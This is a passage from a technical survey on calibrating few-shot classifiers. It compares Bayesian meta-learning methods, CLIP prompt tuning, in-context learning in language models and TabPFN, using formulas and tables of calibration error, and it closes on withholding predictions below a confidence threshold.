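| Bayesian MAML | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| VAMPIRE | 0.008 | 0.038 |

The published 95% intervals on the ECEs are between ±0.002 and ±0.006, so the random sampling of tasks doesn't explain VAMPIRE's lead. The intervals don't account for the choice of test classes, though. Each of the 20 classes appears in a quarter of the tasks, and a different 20 might give a different gap.

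Every Bayesian method was better calibrated than MAML, but MAML's error was already small. Its ECE of 0.041 means that its mean confidence was within 4.1 points of its accuracy. This is expected on classes from the training dataset, where the query loss has already limited the size of the logits. The experiment shows that averaging can remove a small error on familiar images, but not that it can remove a 25-point error on unfamiliar ones.

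Good calibration also didn't always come with good predictions. In a regression test where half the tasks were sine curves and half were straight lines, VAMPIRE was better calibrated than Bayesian MAML but less accurate, with a mean squared error of 2.24, against 1.12 for Bayesian MAML and 1.96 for plain MAML. There was no such conflict on miniImageNet, where VAMPIRE's 1-shot accuracy was 51.5%, compared with a published 48.7% for MAML.

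### A prior over class means and covariances

Averaging over every weight in a network takes a lot of computation and gives only an approximate result. *Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) freezes a pretrained feature extractor and averages only over the last step, where the integral can be computed exactly. Its method, MetaQDA, builds on quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance, whereas a prototypical network assumes round Gaussians of one fixed width.

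Five images are far too few to estimate a covariance in hundreds of dimensions. Plain QDA classified 34.5% of 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet queries correctly with a four-layer network and 27.1% with a much larger one, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. A simple hand-set prior raised these figures to 71.4% and 81.2%. Learning the prior from training tasks raised them to 72.6% and 84.3%, so most of the gain in accuracy comes from having any sensible prior.

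The derivation is easiest with a single feature. Let a class have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, both unknown. The prior has four parameters: a typical mean $m$, a typical sum of squares $S_0$, and two numbers, $\kappa$ and $\nu$, which state how many images' worth of evidence the prior carries about the mean and about the variance. After $K$ support images with average $c$, the parameters become

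$$\kappa_K = \kappa + K, \qquad \nu_K = \nu + K, \qquad m_K = \frac{\kappa m + K c}{\kappa + K}$$

$$S_K = S_0 + \sum_i (x_i - c)^2 + \frac{\kappa K}{\kappa + K}(c - m)^2$$

If $\sigma^2$ were known, averaging over the unknown mean would give a normal distribution for the query, centred on $m_K$ with variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/\kappa_K)$. That is the earlier $1 + 1/K$ correction for few shots, with the prior's evidence added to the count. Averaging over the unknown variance as well mixes narrow and wide normal curves, and the mixture works out as

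$$p(x \mid S) \;\propto\; \left[S_K + \frac{(x - m_K)^2}{1 + 1/\kappa_K}\right]^{-(\nu_K + 1)/2}$$

This is a Student-t distribution. Its tails fall off as a power of the distance, much more slowly than a normal curve's, because a distant query might mean that the class is wider than it looked.

The tails change the classifier's confidence on queries far from every prototype. The table uses two equally wide classes centred at $1$ and $-1$, as in the earlier example where confidence went to 1. The Student-t version has the same scale and five degrees of freedom ($\nu_K = 5$).

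| Query position | Confidence, normal | Confidence, Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 | above 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.76 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.53 |

With the Student-t, confidence rises at first and then falls back towards 50%. In practice, two things weaken this protection. First, if one class is wider than the other, the classifier assigns all distant queries to the wider class. At five degrees of freedom, a class with twice the variance would get 85% of the probability. Second, with $d$ features, $\nu$ must exceed $d - 1$, so with 640 features the exponent is above 320. A query on the line through the two class means then has to be extremely far away before confidence falls.

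### How much comes from the averaging?

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of MetaQDA. One averages over the means and covariances, as above, and the other uses only the most plausible mean and covariance for each class. Comparing them is the cleanest available test of averaging in few-shot classification, because both versions use the same features and the same form of prior.

Kim and Hospedales (2023), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Deep Few-Shot Meta Learning*, later added a method called NIW-Meta, which treats all the weights as uncertain, including those of the feature extractor. For each training task it runs a few steps of noisy gradient descent to find the weights that suit the task and how sharply the loss curves around them. It then combines these with the prior by a formula. For one weight, if the task favours the value $\bar{m}$ with precision $a$ and the prior is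 centred on $m_0$ with precision $b$, the posterior has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{a\bar{m} + b\,m_0}{a + b}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{a + b}$$

On a new task, NIW-Meta adapts its distribution over networks to the support set, samples several networks from it and averages their predictions.

The table gives ECEs in percent on 5-way miniImageNet tasks. "Scaled" means after fitting a temperature on validation tasks from the same dataset.

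| Method | Raw, 1-shot | Raw, 5-shot | Scaled, 1-shot | Scaled, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Four-layer network* | | | | |
| Linear classifier | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| MetaQDA, single best estimate | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| MetaQDA, averaged | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| NIW-Meta | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| *Large network (WRN-28-10)* | | | | |
| Linear classifier | 33.2 | 36.8 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
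| MetaQDA, single best estimate | 31.2 | 17.4 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| MetaQDA, averaged | 30.7 | 15.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| NIW-Meta | 10.8 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

With the four-layer network, averaging removed nearly half of MetaQDA's calibration error before temperature scaling. With the large network, it removed almost none, while scaling with a single temperature cut the 1-shot error from 30.7% to 2.7%. A scaled linear classifier on the large network (4.9% and 2.3%) is far better calibrated than MetaQDA with averaging but no scaling. Combining averaging with scaling gives the lowest errors, but MetaQDA's error is then at most 1.2 points lower with averaging than with a single estimate.

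MetaQDA's training objective may explain the large raw errors. A prototypical network is trained to maximize the probability of the true class given the image, whereas MetaQDA's published objective maximizes the density of the query's features under its true class. This would also lead to the right class probabilities if each class's features were Gaussian, but otherwise nothing in the objective corrects the probabilities.

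The direction of the error varies between rows. At five shots, the linear classifier on the large network was right 83.2% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 16.8 points of its 36.8-point error, and underconfidence accounts for at least 20. Averaged MetaQDA was right 84.3% of the time on the same features, so its mean confidence was either very close to 100% or, if it was underconfident, about 68%. The huge exponent in the Student-t formula makes near-certainty plausible, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which is correct.

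Zhang and colleagues also tried a non-Bayesian variant, which uses MAML to learn a starting covariance. Its 1-shot ECE on the four-layer network was 52.8%, which they compare with 8.0% for "Bayesian" MetaQDA. But 8.0% is the score of the single-estimate version in their own calibration results, so the comparison is about having a learned prior and says little about averaging. (The 52.8% is odd in itself. At an accuracy of 54.3%, neither overconfidence alone nor underconfidence alone could produce it in a 5-way task.)

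NIW-Meta's advantage is harder to attribute to averaging. The method also trains the feature extractor, which MetaQDA leaves frozen, and Kim and Hospedales report no ECE for a version with the same training but no averaging.

### Averaging over functions

A Gaussian process puts the prior on the classifier's outputs instead of its weights. For any set of images, the logits of a class have a joint normal distribution, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ sets the covariance between the logits of two images. In few-shot versions, the kernel is usually a scaled cosine similarity between features from a trained network. Similar images should then have similar logits, so each support label is most informative about queries that resemble its image.

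A single support image is enough to show the effect. Suppose that it has the label $+1$, that the kernel equals the similarity $\rho$ between the query and this image, and that the labels carry noise of variance 0.1. The score of the query has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\rho}{1.1}, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1.1}$$

At a similarity of 0.9, the mean is 0.82 and the variance is 0.26. At a similarity of 0.1, the mean is 0.09 and the variance is 0.99, which is close to the prior. A query that resembles nothing in the support set therefore gets nearly equal probabilities for all classes.

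These formulas are exact only if the labels are numbers with normal noise. Class labels aren't, and the methods handle this differently. DKT treats the labels as the numbers $+1$ and $-1$. OVE ("one-vs-each") replaces the softmax with a product of pairwise comparisons. Logistic softmax replaces the exponential in the softmax with the logistic function $g(f) = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$. The last two changes make it possible to sample or approximate the posterior efficiently by adding extra random variables.

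The choice of formula affects confidence before the model has seen any data. In Snell and Zemel's test with random logits, the Gaussian and OVE formulas often gave high confidence, but logistic softmax rarely did. A typical draw, with logits of 1.2, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.2, shows why.

| Formula | Probability of class $k$ is proportional to | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic softmax | $g(f_k)$ | 0.31 |
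| Softmax | $e^{f_k}$ | 0.48 |
| OVE | $\prod_{j \ne k} g(f_k - f_j)$ | 0.69 |
| Gaussian (noise variance 1) | $e^{2f_k}$ | 0.73 |

The Gaussian formula is a softmax with a temperature of one half, because the ratio between the densities of $+1$ and $-1$ under a normal curve centred on $f_k$ is $e^{2f_k}$. OVE multiplies four pairwise comparisons as though each were separate evidence, although all four involve the same logit. With two classes there is one comparison, and OVE equals the softmax. Logistic softmax has the opposite problem because $g$ can't exceed 1. If four logits are zero, even an infinite fifth logit gets a probability of only $1/(1 + 4 \times 0.5) = 0.33$.

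Ke and colleagues add a temperature $\tau$ to logistic softmax by using $g(f_k/\tau)$, which lets users adjust this built-in confidence. Lowering $\tau$ alone doesn't always make the classifier confident. They prove that as $\tau$ approaches zero, the classes with positive logits share the probability equally, while if every logit is negative, the class with the largest logit gets all of it. In the example above, $\tau = 0.1$ raises confidence only from 0.31 to 0.40. They also prove that subtracting a large enough constant from all the logits turns logistic softmax into the ordinary softmax. Subtracting 5 in the example gives 0.48, the softmax value. This fits Snell and Zemel's experience that logistic softmax needed a learned average logit to be well calibrated.

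These tendencies describe single functions drawn from the prior. Averaged over all draws, each formula gives every class a probability of 20%, by symmetry. The tendencies matter once there are data, because they determine how confident the predictions are from each function that still fits, but training can offset them through the kernel's scale or the noise variance. They are a poor guide to how confident the trained classifier will be. On a small flower dataset with three classes, Snell and Zemel found that the supposedly overconfident Gaussian formula had the lowest ECE with up to 15 examples per class. DKT also uses that formula, and its large raw errors in the bird comparison probably came from underconfidence.

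### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee at the start of this section requires that tasks come from the prior. A prior learned from everyday objects can exclude the classifiers that a new domain requires, and then all the classifiers in the average may agree on a wrong answer. NIW-Meta assumes that test tasks are drawn from the training distribution. It uses the new support set to update the weights for the task but not the shared prior, on the grounds that the training data outweigh the support set.

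One reply is that the support set can correct the prior within the task. MetaQDA does update its variances, which a prototypical network can't do. How far they move depends on how strong the prior is. Suppose that the training classes had a variance of 1 and the new classes have a variance of 4. Five support images then add about 16 to the sum of squares. Ignoring the uncertainty in the means, the variance estimate $S_K/\nu_K$ is

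$$\frac{20 + 16}{20 + 5} = 1.44 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{4 + 16}{4 + 5} = 2.22$$

for priors worth 20 images and 4 images. A reported 95% should be about 74% with the strong prior and 84% with the weak one, compared with 68% for a classifier that never updates its scale. So the correction is real and incomplete. The learned strength depends on how much the variances differ among the training classes, and a narrow set of training classes will tend to produce a strong prior, which is the wrong thing to carry into a new domain.

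Training on more varied tasks should give a broader prior. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this when they learned MetaQDA's prior from eight image datasets and measured its accuracy on five others. Accuracy on the five was 68.8%, compared with 68.1% for nearest prototypes on the same features. Both they and Kim and Hospedales measured calibration only on miniImageNet, so it is still unknown whether more varied training makes classifiers with these priors better calibrated on other datasets.

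Every few-shot method depends on its training tasks. MAML learns its starting weights from them too, and then produces a single classifier. A Bayesian method has the same weakness, but arguably it at least accounts for some uncertainty. That is a reasonable argument for averaging, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. The Chaser version of Bayesian MAML averages 20 particles, and it was more than 30 points overconfident on noisy images. On the shift from miniImageNet to birds, OVE was well calibrated, but so was a plain prototypical network.

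Snell and Zemel's noise results suggest that other design choices can matter more than whether a method averages over classifiers. They trained two versions of logistic softmax with the same prior family and likelihood, one to fit all the labels in a task and the other to predict the query labels. Both were trained on miniImageNet and tested on bird images with Gaussian noise. The first was 22.4% accurate with a Brier score of 0.799, about what uniform guessing would give. The second was 34.7% accurate with a Brier score of 0.754, the best of the twelve classifiers tested.

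A practitioner can partly check the prior before trusting it. For MetaQDA, the probability density of the support features under the learned prior can be computed exactly. If this density is much lower on the new task than on tasks from held-out classes of the training dataset, the prior fits the new task poorly, and the averaged confidence is no more trustworthy than any other confidence estimate. The check can't detect a prior that fits the features well but leads to the wrong boundary between the classes.

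### What the averaging costs

The computation a method needs depends mainly on how much of the network it treats as uncertain. MetaQDA and the Gaussian processes run each image through the feature extractor once. Methods that vary the whole network need a separate pass for every sampled set of weights, so ten samples take roughly ten times the computation per query.

VAMPIRE stores a mean and a variance for every weight, and its training differentiates through the adaptation steps, as MAML's does. PLATIPUS needs two extra gradient steps per task. Bayesian MAML compares every pair of particles, and its memory use grows with their number. When Snell and Zemel trained amortised Bayesian meta-learning on a small four-layer network, they could fit no more than five samples on their GPU.

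NIW-Meta avoids differentiating through the adaptation steps. With five noisy gradient steps, training on a task takes about six times as much computation as it does for a prototypical network. Kim and Hospedales found that NIW-Meta needed less memory than MAML with a single step and ran at a similar speed.

For Gaussian processes, the computation needed to draw one sample of the logits grows as $CN^3$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $N$ the number of support images. For a 5-way 5-shot task, that is about 78,000 operations, up to a constant factor. OVE runs 20 parallel chains of 50 steps at test time, for a total of about 78 million operations, which is still modest compared with running a hundred images through a network. Ten times as many support images would require a thousand times as many operations. Ke and colleagues replace the sampling with a faster direct approximation.

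MetaQDA needs the least computation of the Bayesian methods because it calculates both its updates and its averages directly from formulas. Zhang and colleagues report that methods with frozen features train in under an hour, while strong competitors that train the whole network take more than ten hours.

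## Calibrating few-shot classifiers built on large pretrained models

Most few-shot classifiers in 2026 start from a large model that someone else has pretrained. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely used approach, which is to freeze a pretrained encoder for images, text or sound and fit a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to its features. The table compares this approach with three others.

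| Classifier | How it learns the new classes | What replaces the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder plus a simple classifier | Fits the simple classifier to the support features | The encoder's pretraining data |
| Vision-language model with a tuned prompt | Adjusts a few input vectors by gradient descent | Images with captions |
| Language model with examples in its prompt | Processes the support set without changing any weights | Large amounts of text |
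| TabPFN | Processes the support set without changing any weights | Synthetic tables |

The earlier definitions and measures, and some of the causes, apply to all four. Logistic regression on frozen features, for example, is a last-layer classifier with far more features than support images, so its confidence depends heavily on the penalty for large weights. Unfamiliar tasks are harder to identify. A network trained only on miniImageNet was trained on no chest X-rays. But CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned images that the company never published, so outsiders can't check what they included.

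### Why a tuned prompt is overconfident on new classes

CLIP is a cosine classifier whose prototypes come from text. One encoder turns the image into a vector, and another does the same for a phrase describing each class, such as "a photo of a beagle". CLIP multiplies the cosine similarities by a learned scale of about 100, so in a two-class comparison a lead of 0.015 in similarity gives a confidence of 82%, and a lead of 0.03 gives 95%.

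Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors and leaves both encoders frozen. CoOp, the best-known version, fits these vectors to a few images from each "base" class. The same vectors then precede the names of "novel" classes, for which the user has no images. The training and test classes are therefore mismatched, and the names of the novel classes take the place of a support set.

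Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, found that tuning shrinks the gap between the top two logits on base classes, making the model underconfident, and widens it on novel classes, making the model overconfident. The gap may widen on novel classes because all classes share the learned vectors. A change that helps with the base classes also moves the text vectors of the novel classes, and the training loss includes no novel images that would penalise a bad move. If the move doubles a lead from 0.015 to 0.03, confidence rises from 82% to 95% whether or not the answer is right.

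Tuning used 16 images per class, and the results are averages over 11 datasets. MaPLe is a prompt-tuning method that also adds learned vectors to the image encoder. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy, base | ECE, base | Accuracy, novel | ECE, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 69.5 | 3.58 | 74.3 | 4.43 |
| CoOp | 81.0 | 6.35 | 68.3 | 12.45 |
| CoOp with the remedy | 82.6 | 2.93 | 69.3 | 4.79 |
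| MaPLe | 82.4 | 3.19 | 75.2 | 5.76 |
| MaPLe with the remedy | 82.8 | 2.78 | 75.1 | 4.23 |

If CoOp's calibration error on novel classes comes entirely from overconfidence, its mean confidence on those classes is about 81%, compared with at most 79% for untuned CLIP. In that case, tuning raised mean confidence by at least two percentage points while lowering accuracy by six.

The remedy adds two terms to the training loss. The first uses the margin $m_i$, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit:

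$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha\,\text{mean}(m_i) + \beta\,\text{Var}(m_i)$$

This rewards a large average margin, which counters underconfidence on the base classes, and penalises margins that vary a lot between images. The second term keeps the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the tuned text vectors close to those of the original CLIP, $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$:

$$L_{\text{moment}} = \|\mu - \mu_0\|^2 + \|\Sigma - \Sigma_0\|_F^2$$

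Individual class vectors can still move, as long as the whole set keeps its centre and spread.

The second term seems to account for nearly all of the calibration improvement on novel classes. The paper reports an average ECE of 5.09% for MaPLe with the margin term alone, but the ten scores behind that figure average 6.15%, the same as plain MaPLe on those datasets. With both terms, the average is 4.48%. The lack of improvement from the margin term alone fits the paper's warning that this term can widen the gap in favour of a wrong class.

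On novel classes, untuned CLIP with a handwritten prompt is five points more accurate than CoOp with the remedy, and slightly better calibrated. So for CoOp, the remedy mostly undoes the damage from tuning, and someone using CoOp could go back to the handwritten prompt for tasks made up of novel classes. MaPLe with the remedy is a better choice, since it roughly matches CLIP on novel classes and is 13 points more accurate on base classes.

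Temperature scaling was much less effective. With it, novel-class ECE was 9.45% for CoOp and 7.28% for MaPLe, the latter worse than without it. This is unsurprising if the temperature came from the base classes, because underconfident base classes call for a temperature below 1, which raises confidence on the novel classes too. However, the rows with and without temperature scaling differ in accuracy, which a temperature can't change, so they must come from separate training runs and don't isolate the effect of temperature scaling. DAC, which adjusts the temperature of each novel class according to how far its text vector lies from those of other classes, reached 7.00% for CoOp and 4.61% for MaPLe.

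Sharifdeen and colleagues tested only MaPLe on shifted images, where it needed little correction. They used four variants of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The variants consist of newly collected photographs, sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs chosen because they fooled an older network. The average ECE fell from 3.19% to 2.82%, with about three-quarters of the improvement coming from the renditions. In a second set of results, labelled as novel classes, it fell from 3.14% to 2.75%. The accuracies in the two sets are almost identical, so the second probably isn't independent evidence.

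MaPLe's large calibration errors were on new classes of specialised images, with an ECE of 11% to 12.2% on aircraft models, flower species, textures and satellite images. With the remedy, ECE was still 7% to 10%, and accuracy on the satellite images fell from 75.9% to 67.6%.

### CalShift's two penalties

*Confidence-calibrated covariate shift correction for few-shot classification in Vision-Language Models* proposes CalShift, which also changes the training loss:

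$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_1 I(\theta) + \lambda_2\,\text{CMP}$$

The first penalty, $I(\theta)$, is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the weights $\theta$ change. The hope is that a model with a flatter likelihood, whose predictions barely change when its weights move a little, will also perform better on shifted images.

The second is the confidence misalignment penalty (CMP), which applies to images that the model gets wrong. It divides the probability of the true class $y$ by the total probability of the classes ranked above it:

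$$\text{CMP} = \frac{p_y}{\sum_{k:\,p_k > p_y} p_k}$$

The stated aim is to move probability from those wrong classes back to the true one, but the formula as printed does the opposite. If the true class has a probability of 0.3 and a wrong class has 0.6, the penalty is 0.5. If the true class drops to 0.1 and the wrong one rises to 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.125, so minimising it would favour the worse prediction. The experiments presumably used the opposite sign or the inverse ratio.

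The paper's headline result, an ECE reduction of up to 5.82%, is a relative figure. It comes from Office-Home, a set of household objects in several visual styles, where CoOp's ECE fell from 2.92% to 2.75%. Across eight shifted datasets, the reductions ranged from 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points. Differences that small can easily arise from retraining the same model. On the ImageNet photographs chosen to fool a network, ECE fell from 15.34% to 15.00%, still nearly twice untuned CLIP's 8.34%.

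The gains in accuracy are larger, up to 3.5 points on Office-Home and on VLCS, another multi-domain dataset. But the results on shifted data give accuracy with only the Fisher penalty and ECE with only the CMP, so they don't show how the full method affects calibration.

### Language models that classify from examples in the prompt

A language model can classify text without further training. The user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt, adds the query, and reads off the probability of each label. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) cites work that explains this as meta-learning, with pretraining as the meta-training and the examples in the prompt as the support set.

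LLaMA, an open family of models from 2023, was tested with 0 to 8 examples. As the 7-billion-parameter version received more examples, its accuracy rose, but its expected calibration error (ECE) got worse at first and began to improve from about the third example. The table shows this version's results on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
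|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 10.8% |
| 8 | 95.4% | 6.4% |

Some of this calibration error must be underconfidence, since with eight examples the model was wrong only 4.6% of the time but had an ECE of 6.4%. The underconfidence is clearer in the 30-billion-parameter version, which with one example had an accuracy of 93.0% and an ECE of 16.3%, so at least 9.3 points were underconfidence.

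The definition of confidence may be partly responsible. On news stories with four possible labels, the larger model's mean confidence without examples was 21%, which would be impossible if the four probabilities added up to 1. Some of the probability must have gone to words that aren't labels, and the first few examples show the model which words to use. On questions that required written reasoning before the answer, the models were consistently overconfident instead.

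More recent models have similar problems. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) tested three open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and answering medical questions. Accuracy generally rose with more examples, but the ECE improved only slightly. On one task, deciding whether a model should call an external tool, the ECE got worse while accuracy stayed stable.

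CalibFormer corrects the model's confidence using the labels already in the prompt. As the language model processes the prompt, it assigns a probability to each example's label based on the examples before it. Comparing these predictions with the true labels shows how far to trust the model on this task. This resembles holding out support examples, but it needs only one pass through the prompt when each label is one token.

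CalibFormer is a small network of 0.61 million parameters that takes five numbers for each position in the prompt. Two are the highest and second-highest label probabilities. The other three describe the previous example: whether the prediction was right, the probability of the true label, and the squared error of that probability. CalibFormer uses this sequence to estimate the chance that the answer to the query is right. A search then finds the temperature that gives the predicted label that probability.

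Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on other models and tasks. The table shows average ECEs, in percent, for randomly chosen examples. The middle column uses one temperature per prompt, fitted to the same predictions on the examples. The Gemini averages cover four tasks, and the others cover eight.

| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature | CalibFormer |
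|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

Even the single temperature helped a lot, whereas Li and colleagues made calibration worse by fitting one on 20 examples. The size of the original error probably explains much of the difference. A noisy correction can improve a classifier that is 20 points off but may harm one that is only a few points off. On a task where Qwen's ECE was only 4.9% before correction, the single temperature raised it to 7.0% and CalibFormer to 5.4%.

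Some of the remaining error is sampling noise, probably one or two points, because most runs scored only 300 queries.

In all these tests, the examples and the queries came from the same dataset. If the examples were easier than the queries, CalibFormer would probably overestimate the model's accuracy, but the study didn't test this. The four models are also not among the most capable of late 2026.

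Fine-tuning a language model on one task and using it on others can produce much larger calibration errors. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on a set of easy science questions and tested it on three other sets. The results clearly show the effect of accuracy falling while confidence doesn't, although the experiment isn't few-shot. The last column adds the ECE to the accuracy, which gives mean confidence if all the error is overconfidence.

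| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science (same source as training) | 92.8% | 6.5% | 99% |
| Other science questions (SciQ) | 92.4% | 6.7% | 99% |
| Harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 79.8% | 18.3% | 98% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.1% | 25.4% | 97% |

Their remedy is to save a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning, when calibration is best, and penalise later versions for drifting from the copy's predictions. They also use the copy's features to build prototypes, whose predictions are a second target. On the common-sense questions, this halved the ECE to 12.5%, with slightly higher accuracy.

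### TabPFN on data unlike its synthetic training tasks

TabPFN is a network that predicts class probabilities for unlabelled table rows from a set of labelled ones. It was meta-trained on synthetic tables to minimise the log loss on held-out rows. Minimising that loss brings its output as close as possible to a Bayesian average whose prior is the process that generated the tables. TabPFN approximates this average in one pass, but the usual guarantee for such an average covers only tables like the synthetic ones.

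Zhang and colleagues tested TabPFN v2.5 on frozen features from 11 image, text and audio encoders, after reducing the number of features in most runs. They compared it with eight other classifiers in 22,820 test runs, using between 5 and 1,000 labelled examples per class. TabPFN had the best average rank on both ECE and log loss. In ten-class tasks with 100 examples per class, the other classifiers' average ECE was 2.1 to 5.3 times as high as TabPFN's.

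Good calibration therefore carried over to very different data, but the evidence is weakest when there are very few labels. With five examples per class, TabPFN's accuracy averaged 74.2%, compared with 78.7% for logistic regression. TabPFN had the lowest average ECE only with 20 or more examples per class. With 100 or more, temperature scaling lowered the other classifiers' ECE to that of uncorrected TabPFN. Much of TabPFN's advantage in ECE therefore comes from getting the scale of the logits about right without extra labels, which is most useful with perhaps 20 to 50 examples per class.

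TabPFN can also replace the last layer of a fine-tuned encoder. In tests on one image, one text and one audio dataset, the fine-tuned models' own last layers had average ECEs between 13% and 23%. Replacing them with TabPFN lowered the average to 7% with 5 or 20 examples per class and 2% with 400 or more. But on the text dataset, TabPFN was better calibrated on the original features than on the fine-tuned ones.

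The worst score in these tests was an ECE of 79%, for an encoder fine-tuned on 50 recordings of each spoken digit. This classifier was underconfident. It was right 98.7% of the time, so its mean confidence must have been only about 20%. Training had stopped on the basis of validation accuracy, before the logits had grown large enough for confidence to match accuracy.

In these experiments, the labelled rows and the queries came from the same source. There is less evidence on shifts between the two. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Helli and colleagues in which TabPFN had a better ECE than XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, when the data changed over time. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that all nine models it tested predicted less well under shift, with drops of 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift.

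A change in the data doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies how to detect harmful shifts for TabPFN and a similar model, classifies the shifts in its 14 datasets from catastrophic to benign. A detector that flags any unusual table would therefore also flag tasks on which the classifier is still reliable.

### When lowering confidence makes matters worse

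Most of the remedies in the earlier sections lower confidence, which makes calibration worse if the classifier is already underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that underconfidence is common among newer vision models. It compared ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which date from 2021 to 2023, with three older designs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, mostly from underconfidence. An older vision transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but had an ECE of 3.8%.

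They then applied 19 types of image corruption at five levels of severity. As expected, the older models became more overconfident as the corruption got worse. The newer models also lost accuracy, but their ECE fell because they had been underconfident, so the drop brought their accuracy closer to their confidence. On newly collected ImageNet photographs, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

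As in the bird comparison, a falling ECE isn't evidence of robustness when a classifier starts out underconfident. Starting underconfident does still leave a useful margin before the classifier becomes overconfident. If ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary photographs is all underconfidence, its mean confidence there is about 77%, nine points below its accuracy. It remained underconfident even on severely corrupted images.

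Temperature scaling on familiar images removes that margin of underconfidence. It raised ConvNeXt's confidence on ordinary photographs, cutting its ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. If accuracy then fell by nine points and confidence didn't change, the scaled model would be about nine points overconfident, while the original would be well calibrated. EVA followed this pattern. At the two highest levels of corruption, its ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

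The right correction therefore depends on the expected shift. For familiar images, an underconfident model needs a temperature below 1. Label smoothing, averaging over classifiers or requiring a temperature of at least 1 would leave the underconfidence unchanged or make it worse. For severe shifts, making no correction may be better than fitting a temperature on familiar images. Including some unrelated images in the calibration set, as the 2025 dataset-shift study recommends, is a compromise.

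The finding may not extend to specialised images, for which people often need few-shot classifiers. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the designs on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. When they corrupted the skin photographs, calibration error rose along with classification error for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suggest that the newer models' behaviour on ImageNet comes from pretraining on very many similar images rather than from their design. Even their smallest medical dataset had 780 images, far more than a typical support set, so the result for a handful of X-rays could be different again. The first thing to check before choosing a remedy is whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on a sample of labelled images from the new domain.

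## Deciding when to withhold a prediction

A classifier that can decline to answer needs to be reliable only on the queries it answers. Usually, it answers when its confidence is above a set threshold and refers the other queries to a person. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral, answering is worthwhile when the chance of error is below a tenth, so the threshold should be 0.9. This assumes that the person is always right and that the classifier's confidence is correct.

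### What overconfidence does to a threshold

Suppose a two-class classifier labels 1,000 queries from a task on which its log-odds are twice too large.

| Reported confidence | Queries | True accuracy | Errors implied by confidence | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 91% | 4 | 37 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 81% | 15 | 56 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 67% | referred | referred |

With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier answers 700 queries. Its confidence implies 19 errors, but it makes about 93, an error rate of 13%. In the group at 0.95 confidence, nearly one answer in five is wrong, although the threshold was meant to exclude answers with more than a one in ten chance of error.

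On this task, predictions reported at 98.8% confidence are right 90% of the time, so the threshold should be 0.988 instead of 0.9. The classifier would then answer only the 400 queries with the highest confidence and refer twice as many as before. Dividing the logits by 2 and keeping the threshold at 0.9 would have the same effect.

### Ranking errors and being calibrated

Raising the threshold works in this example because the wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than the right ones. Withholding predictions depends on this ordering. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) distinguishes it from calibration, which concerns the overall level of confidence.

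A classifier that assigns 0.8 confidence to each of 100 predictions and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. A second classifier assigns 0.99 to 80 correct predictions and 0.98 to 20 wrong ones. It is overconfident by about 19 points, but withholding every prediction below 0.985 removes all its errors.

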